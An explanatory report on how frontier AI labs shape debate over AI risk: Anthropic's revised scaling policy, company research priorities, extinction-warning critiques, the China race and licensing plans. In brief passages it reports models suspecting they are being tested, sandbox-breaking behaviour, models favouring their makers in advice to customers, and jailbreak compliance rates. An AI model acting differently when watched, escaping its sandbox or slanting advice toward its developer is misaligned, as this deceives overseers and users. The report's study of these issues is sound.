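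| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research |
| Who decides that safeguards are adequate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
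| What happens if rivals are less careful | Anthropic promises to delay only in limited circumstances | OpenAI may relax its requirements, if it says so publicly | Google DeepMind warns that its safeguards may protect society only if others match them |

None of these frameworks gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed a commitment to pause if the company could not meet the necessary safety procedures in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, in which the safety levels required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause deployment as well.

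Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Governments had been slow to act. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence agencies.

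Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

These are serious arguments, and Anthropic could have avoided making them by keeping its promise and defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would never have to pause. It considered this and decided that it would undermine the policy's purpose. But the company had known since 2023 that a single lab might not be able to achieve the later safeguards, and it made the promise anyway, hoping that governments would help by the time it needed them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders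 who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead first. If every competitor with a similarly capable model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, though Anthropic could still choose to pause. The company gave that situation as its reason for the change.

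The change soon had practical consequences. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research. Its plans for that point include recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for signs of trouble, but they do not include a pause. The old policy might not have required one either, because Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards it would need at that level.

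Anthropic now sets itself public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed one goal in October 2026, ahead of schedule. The goal was to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic also wrote the report in which it judged whether it had succeeded.

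### Which risks company researchers study

Labs also influence what people know about AI risk by choosing what to research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The study divides credit for a paper among its authors' institutions, which leaves the companies with 1,527 papers and the universities with 3,578.

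They found that company safety research concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers had titles or abstracts containing words associated with risks that arise once people use the products. The rates in this table are calculated from their rounded counts.

| Risk area | Company papers | University papers | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
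|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |

The last row fits a commercial explanation well. Companies studied errors at twice the rate universities did, and customers will pay for a model that makes fewer of them. Companies studied misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate. But the universities also published very little on persuasion and addiction, even though they had no chatbot to protect. Strauss and colleagues think this is partly because the companies hold the records of what users ask and what the models answer.

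The counts are rough because a study of a medical risk may not use the words "hospital" or "clinician" in its abstract, and because the search excluded the long safety documents that labs publish with new models. The researchers recommend that AI companies disclose more, and they belong to a project that campaigns for this.

### Grants and unwelcome results

AI labs fund some of the risk research done outside them. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with contributions from several philanthropists. The fund was mainly meant to support new ways to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. A separate nonprofit was to administer the money, which is part of a funding firewall, but the advisory committee included people from AI companies. Two months later OpenAI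 offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

Grants like these can produce useful work, but a funder can influence a field without suppressing anything. If most of the available money is for testing models in laboratories, fewer researchers will study what chatbots do to lonely teenagers.

AI researchers' ties to industry go beyond grants. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a finding that a large majority of the computer science faculty in one study had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. It also reports that a prominent article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had not disclosed their ties to businesses that regulation might affect. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. The group later added a note that some of its members had unlisted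 affiliations, but did not name them.

Some researchers at AI labs have complained that their employers would not publish unwelcome findings. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to release work on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI that year, told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI said the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

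Google had a similar dispute in 2020 with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics research. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru had resigned, but she said Google had fired her.

Labs publish some findings that make their products look worse. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it disclosed that the model suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). This makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A company known for its warnings may find it easier to admit that a model is hard to understand than to admit that it puts people out of work.

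### Models that go easy on their makers

The models themselves may be biased towards the companies that built them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models were gentler about their own makers than about other companies. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, used 25 ways of asking about them, and scored how favourably each model discussed each story. They had registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis that gives a striking result.

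The study found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their makers, with a difference so large that it would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. It found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one case, a Claude model was asked what a customer should do after waiting more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and it advised keeping the subscription.

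The bias was modest. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no favouritism towards the maker) to 1 (total favouritism). The bias may be unintentional. Finke and Casper discuss whether developers trained it in deliberately, caused it by accident, or whether it emerged in the models on its own.

Even an accidental bias could matter, because labs have begun to use models to check their own safety work. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model that is lenient about a billing dispute might still be strict about a safety argument, but someone should test this before counting the model's review as a second opinion.

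### The argument that extinction warnings are marketing

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns about harm from automated decisions, published *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), which compares AI executives with cigarette companies. Cigarette companies responded to evidence of cancer by asking for more research. The article argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies that built the technology can control it.

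Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Earlier official documents on AI risk, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing more powerful models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed the pause. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the statement's words in a speech that also praised voluntary rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they saw the story worked and kept telling it.

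The sequence is suggestive, but other events fit the pattern less well. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the March letter. The EU's 2024 AI Act kept rules on uses such as hiring from the Commission's 2021 draft and added duties for the makers of powerful general models. Some opponents of regulation have also used the tobacco companies' method of calling for more evidence before governments act. Casper and colleagues describe politicians, academics and an investor who did this with AI risks, including catastrophic ones.

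In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Their experiments involved more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. Throughout, they worried more about these present harms than about catastrophe. Politicians and journalists may respond differently because their time is limited.

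The financial argument is that a technology that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to be worth owning. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In an amended filing on 2 November, it told investors that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. On 10 November, nine days before trading began, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

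Warning investors was also a legal precaution. A company that sells shares in the United States can be sued for leaving out an important risk, so its lawyers would want the warning in the filing whether or not anyone hoped it would impress buyers. The filing is therefore weak evidence about the motive. The danger Anthropic reported is also good news for shareholders, because a lab whose AI speeds up its research may build better products sooner, though it may also lose control of them.

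### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Many people without a financial stake in the labs are also worried, which is evidence that the labs did not invent the danger to attract money. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about its dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher who shared the Turing Award with him, signed the extinction statement that year. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 5%.

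The researchers surveyed are more independent than the labs' executives, but not entirely independent. Some work for AI companies, and those who worry about catastrophic risk may have been more willing to answer. Researchers who read the same arguments can also make the same mistake.

The warnings are also older than the companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. In early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

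Employees who leave are an even better test, because they stop benefiting from the company's publicity and may lose money by criticising it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI later let former staff keep such shares. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter that listed human extinction among the possible dangers of AI and said that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

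In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Neither man's criticism helped promote his former employer. But people who leave in protest are rarely typical of the staff, and although their departures are evidence of what they believe, they don't establish that those beliefs are correct.

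After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade and said that current models were low-risk. His job gives him an interest in how people see the company. But he worked on the danger of AI systems with unintended goals at a research nonprofit before joining Anthropic, so he probably did not get the idea from his job.

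### The charge that labs understate the danger

Other critics think the labs are too reassuring. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. Supporters ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported similar criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build self-improving AI.

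The critics also have interests. Both nonprofits depend on donors who share their fears. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, for a one-dollar salary.

Anthropic's main defence is the argument it made in February that stopping alone would leave the least careful companies in front. In September, Amodei also called for the whole industry to slow down. When trading began, he said that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start. Critics can reply that calling for everyone to slow down requires little of Anthropic until others agree. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

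Anthropic's assessments of its newest model, Mythos 5.2, drew further criticism. On 9 November the company rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also said that the model had not met the threshold for automated research, though it called that judgement uncertain. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the low rating but rejected the judgement about the threshold. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing that the threshold had been met. This did not strictly contradict its assessment of Mythos 5.2, because it based the filing on models it had yet to build.

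### What each account predicts

It is more plausible that the labs took up a fear of extinction that many scientists already had, and gain from the attention it brings, than that their warnings are mainly a sales technique. If they were, extinction warnings should come mostly from people with something to sell, and employees should become less alarmed once they leave. Neither prediction has held up well. The more plausible explanation does not require anyone to be lying, and it fits the small number of company papers on misinformation and persuasion.

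If labs understate danger so that they can keep building, we would expect their rules to loosen as their models approach the limits, and outsiders with good access to be more worried than the labs say they are. The pause that Anthropic dropped and the footnote it changed in 2025 fit the first prediction. The second is only partly right, because METR thought the public version of the August report understated how fast Anthropic's AI was improving but agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk.

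Some of Anthropic's decisions, however, were cautious. It activated its stricter safeguards in 2025 without proof that its models needed them, and it kept Mythos Preview from most customers. In November it declared the research threshold met before its current models had clearly reached it. A company determined to play down the danger would have waited, although by then making the declaration no longer risked halting its work.

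The evidence fits a mixture of the two accounts better than either alone. People at the labs can sincerely fear a future model and still judge the present one leniently, because their income and their hopes depend on releasing it. This explanation is compatible with almost anything a lab might do. A harder test would be a lab reaching one of its own thresholds and giving up a profitable model for a long time while its rivals kept selling theirs. OpenAI came closest in August 2026, when it suspended some internal work on Astra, but within a month it announced plans for a broad release.

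## AI labs and the threat of losing to China

AI labs often say they must keep developing AI because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. When they talk to the US government, the rival they name is usually China. They argue that the country with the best AI will gain military power and influence over how everyone else uses the technology, and that China would use both for authoritarian ends. They conclude that the government should help American labs and hold Chinese ones back.

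In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 (Lehane, 2025). He took R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January, as a sign that America's lead was "not wide" and was narrowing.

Anthropic focuses more on computer chips. Its *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its limits on chip sales and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

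### What each request would bring the company

| Company | Request | Link to China | What the company would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws and some liability | Chinese labs can more easily ignore these laws | Lower legal costs and fewer lawsuits |
| OpenAI | Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese labs will train on it anyway | Free data and a stronger defence in court |
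| OpenAI | Loans, tax credits and government purchases of computing power | China can direct money and energy to its labs | Cheaper data centres |
| OpenAI | Faster approval of AI tools for federal agencies | China has ambitious plans for AI in government | Earlier government contracts |
| OpenAI | Bans on Huawei chips and some Chinese models in friendly countries | China could steal data or gain influence | Fewer competitors abroad |
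| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment | Chinese labs lack computing power | Weaker competitors, and perhaps more chips for American buyers |
| Anthropic | An industry-wide ban on serving Chinese-owned companies | Chinese law can compel firms to help the state | American rivals would give up sales that Anthropic has already given up |
| Both | Action against Chinese labs that copy American models | Copying lets China catch up cheaply | Protection for their most valuable product |

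Some of these requests have much more to do with China than others. A limit on chips directly affects Chinese labs. Relief from state laws would not slow them, and would help the United States stay ahead only if those laws seriously slowed American labs. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states, but legislatures reject most bills. He cited SB 1047, a vetoed California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, as an example of the laws he wanted Washington to override. He proposed a voluntary federal partnership for companies instead.

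Lehane used his strongest language about copyright, writing that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones lost the protection of fair use. OpenAI was then facing copyright suits from The New York Times and others, so the government's support on fair use could have been worth a lot of money.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in China, wherever they operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had put security ahead of near-term profit (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). If Anthropic had raised the threat from China only to sell its products, it probably would have kept these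 customers. But Chhabra also asked Congress to consider industry-wide restrictions, and said that his proposed international standards would naturally lead allied countries to prefer American models.

### Complaints about copied models

A lab can improve its model by training it on a stronger model's answers to many questions. This is called distillation, and labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

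On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American work and of finding new ways round OpenAI's defences. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

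DeepSeek, the company that worries Washington most, accounted for less than 1% of that activity by Anthropic's count. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's figures as over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Even 150,000 exchanges could be useful, since DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason with about 800,000 examples. But the count does not measure how much of DeepSeek's progress came from copying Claude.

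The evidence is mainly in the two companies' own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Others have since repeated the accusation with more certainty than this evidence supports. An article on the law and policy site Just Security cited the labs' disclosures and called it "now clear" that engineering alone did not explain China's efficiency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused China of large distillation campaigns in a memo that ASIS International described. The government may have its own evidence, but the article and the memo could both rest on the labs' records, in which case neither independently confirms the accusation.

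OpenAI also objects to Chinese labs learning from its models' output, but its position on copyright is that a model may learn from other people's writing without permission. The cases differ because the Chinese labs allegedly evaded restrictions and broke terms of service. But authors accuse American labs of taking their work improperly too, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books from pirate libraries. Anthropic calls the copying of its models industrial espionage, yet it also wants Congress to clarify that such copying is illegal, which suggests that the law is uncertain.

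### Companies that gain from the opposite policy

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, loses sales when the United States restricts exports. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50%. He argues that if Chinese developers cannot buy American chips, they will help Huawei build a rival industry. Chhabra responds that China intends to become self-sufficient anyway and will buy American chips only until then.

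Huang won an important part of this argument. On 2 December 2025 Chhabra urged the government not to let China buy chips like Nvidia's H200, and six days later President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved customers there. Nvidia is also Anthropic's partner, having agreed a few weeks earlier to invest up to $10 billion in it.

Meta, which released its Llama models for anyone to download, cited the threat from China to argue against export controls on open models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's claim that such controls would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. The article points out that Meta did not mention that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

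Companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models have a reason to play down the risk. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Lehane had warned that users of DeepSeek's models give up their privacy, because Chinese law can force the company to hand over data. That warning is fair for DeepSeek's own app but applies much less to a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, although the model could still contain hidden flaws.

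### The commission that Eric Schmidt chaired

Interested parties had helped to write the official American account of the Chinese threat well before these disputes. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise lawmakers and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. According to EPIC, a privacy group that sued the commission, its 15 members in December 2019 included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the head of Google's cloud AI business and the director of Microsoft's research labs. All four companies sold computing services to the government or wanted to sell it more of them.

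The commission published its final report in March 2021, the same month that Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented it to Congress in *Joint Written Testimony*. It said China's progress in AI should concern all Americans and recommended doubling federal spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Schmidt later said the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

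Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) asked the defence secretary whether Schmidt had a conflict of interest. Her letter cited press reports that he and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. His venture firm had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. The Air Force had selected dozens of other companies on similar terms. Schmidt's firm had also backed Duality Technologies, which won work from a Pentagon research agency while he was chairman. He had personally invested in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI.

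Schmidt disclosed his finances to the government. EPIC's lawsuit revealed that he had filed a 38-page ethics form, and Warren acknowledges that he had reported the Beacon investment. But the public learned of his connection to Beacon only in 2022, after the commission had closed, so people who read its report in 2021 could not have considered its chairman's investments when judging its advice.

The commissioners were "special government employees", a category for temporary advisers. The law barred them from taking a substantial part in any "particular matter" that affected their own finances, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. An adviser could not, for example, help choose a contractor he partly owned. But the rule generally does not cover broad policy that affects a large and varied group, such as a recommendation to spend more on AI, so Schmidt could probably obey it and still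 recommend spending that would help his investments. In her letter, Warren asked whether he had received any waivers or been told to withdraw from particular decisions. She did not conclude that he had broken a rule.

The commission also met in private for its first year. EPIC sued, and a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to release records on request. In June 2020, the same judge ruled in *EPIC v. AI Commission* that it also had to open its meetings.

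Schmidt's family foundation also invested in China. In 2019 it put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with many AI holdings, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. The commission later named Hillhouse in its report as an example of the challenge the West faced. The investment makes it harder to argue that Schmidt exaggerated the threat simply for profit, since restrictions on Chinese AI could have cost the foundation money. It also gave the public another reason to want his holdings disclosed.

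The report has held up fairly well so far. It warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Halfway through that period, China has not done so, but its labs are the closest competitors to American labs.

### How large the gap is

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the AI race into computing power, models and applications. A country can be far ahead in one and level with its rival in another.

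American AI models have a fairly short lead over Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a rough check on the same gap. Anthropic's figure in May was "at least several months". On this point, the labs do not appear to have inflated the threat.

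Lehane's 2025 claim that the lead was narrowing was also reasonable, though R1 was a convenient example because it came out about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, a gap at the low end of Epoch's range.

These measures can miss a lot because they mostly compare released models, and American labs hold back some of their best. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra had solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, and Anthropic says they increasingly keep their best models proprietary. If distillation mainly helps a model do well on popular tests, as Kratsios suggested, test scores will make the gap look smaller than it is.

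The American lead in computing power is much larger. Astral Codex Ten puts American capacity at ten times China's. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The American lead in sales also seems larger than the lead in models. In January 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, although he had an interest in saying so.

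### What losing would mean

Lehane wrote that the race could soon be over, but Anthropic wrote in a 2026 paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. The consequences of China taking the lead depend on what it could do then that it cannot do from a few months behind.

A few months can matter in computer security. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to software makers first, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack systems before anyone repaired them.

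A lead would do much less to prevent repression inside China, another threat Anthropic emphasises. The government already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and a model six months behind the best would be good enough to extend them. Anthropic accepts a version of this point in its paper, where it says that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

Staying ahead also does not stop China from using American models. Chhabra told the Senate that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. He cited this to show what was at stake in the race, but it is better evidence for controlling who can use a model, since the group did not need a Chinese one.

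Some of the losses the labs describe are commercial. In the bad scenario Anthropic describes, Chinese companies win customers in poorer countries because their models are cheap and good enough. That could give Beijing influence, as Anthropic says, but the customers might be better off.

Anthropic's argument about safeguards is stronger. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. If models like that became the best available, the risk of misuse would rise whatever the Chinese government wanted.

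### Whether chip limits slow Chinese labs

People who run Chinese labs say the chip limits hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying the restricted chips "huge, really huge". They have no wish to flatter American policy, though they may hope that complaining will help them get chips.

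R1 is weak evidence that American limits on chip exports to China failed, though it is often cited as proof. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first limits in 2022. The American government did not ban H800 exports to China until a year later.

Chinese labs have also found ways to get around the rules. US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was legal at the time.

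Anthropic's position on chip export limits is hard to test because it can fit either outcome. If Chinese labs fall behind, Anthropic can say that the limits work, and if they keep up, it can blame loopholes and ask for tighter limits. Nvidia's opposing position has a similar problem, since the company can treat every Chinese advance as proof that the limits have failed.

A better test began on 19 November 2026, when the United States started requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such data centres. If Anthropic is right about chip limits, the gap between American and Chinese AI should widen noticeably over the next year or two. If it does not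 widen despite enforcement of the rule, the case for chip limits will be much weaker.

### How the race undermines the call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for the leading labs to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The Trump administration had already ruled out a pause, using the labs' own argument. Four days before Amodei's call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause". He argued that China would not pause, and that if it pulled ahead "nothing else matters". OpenAI had spent 18 months telling the same administration that its lead was slim.

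Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. Officials find the threat of losing to China persuasive because, if American models are about seven months ahead and China keeps its pace, a one-year delay would put the American models five months behind.

Amodei proposes widening the American lead over China first. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* summarises his plan, which combines outside safety reviewers and common standards in democratic countries with strict limits on chip exports, and aims eventually at a global agreement. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, American labs could use some of that time for safety and still be ahead. Anthropic adds that a close race pushes companies to release models too early and makes governments reluctant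 to regulate.

This answer is coherent, and it explains how someone can sincerely want both a slowdown and a bigger lead. But chip limits on China would not give Anthropic or OpenAI a lead over the other, and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, described a race between those two companies. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model also applies only when it is clearly ahead of every competitor, including American ones. A wider national lead would make a slowdown safer, but it would not oblige any lab to slow down.

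China would also have to agree to the last step, and a country that is far behind may not want to sign a treaty that keeps it there. *GT Economic Investigates* quotes an analyst who says the companies want to turn a temporary lead into a permanent barrier, though its publisher, Global Times, is a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons to discredit American labs. Anthropic thinks China would negotiate more seriously from a position of weakness, but neither side has much evidence yet.

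Competition with China is a much weaker objection to ordinary safety rules than to a pause. Suppose testing and reporting requirements used 5% of American labs' computing power, which is probably a high estimate. A tenfold advantage in computing power over China would shrink to 9.5-fold. A government could therefore cite China as its reason for rejecting a pause and still require labs to test their models and publish the results.

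## AI labs that ask for licences and binding rules

The heads of the leading labs have asked governments to require testing, and some have asked for more. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, and said new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers. Licensing, which requires companies to get government permission to develop or release a product, can keep dangerous products off the market, but it can also protect licence holders from new competitors.

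Altman later changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws, which make a lab publish its safety plans and report accidents. Dario Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that stricter rules written earlier might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. He thought Mythos Preview's hacking ability had since settled whether the risks were real, and he called for "more serious and binding regulation".

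### Four plans from one summer

Between 2 June and 14 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, each published a plan.

| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, June | Hassabis, July | Altman, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | The most capable models, with no threshold given | Any model that reaches set benchmark scores, open or closed, from any country | Countries and companies that take part |
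| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | A federal testing centre, plus annual private audits | An industry-funded standards body working with federal agencies | Experts at an international forum |
| Who can block a release | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody | The standards body, once its tests become compulsory | The forum could withhold access to technology |
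| What the company owes if harm follows | Whatever state law already requires | Liability for "severe harms", with no standard of conduct | Not mentioned | Loss of access for breaking the rules |

Amodei compared frontier models to airliners and wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, outsiders would test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

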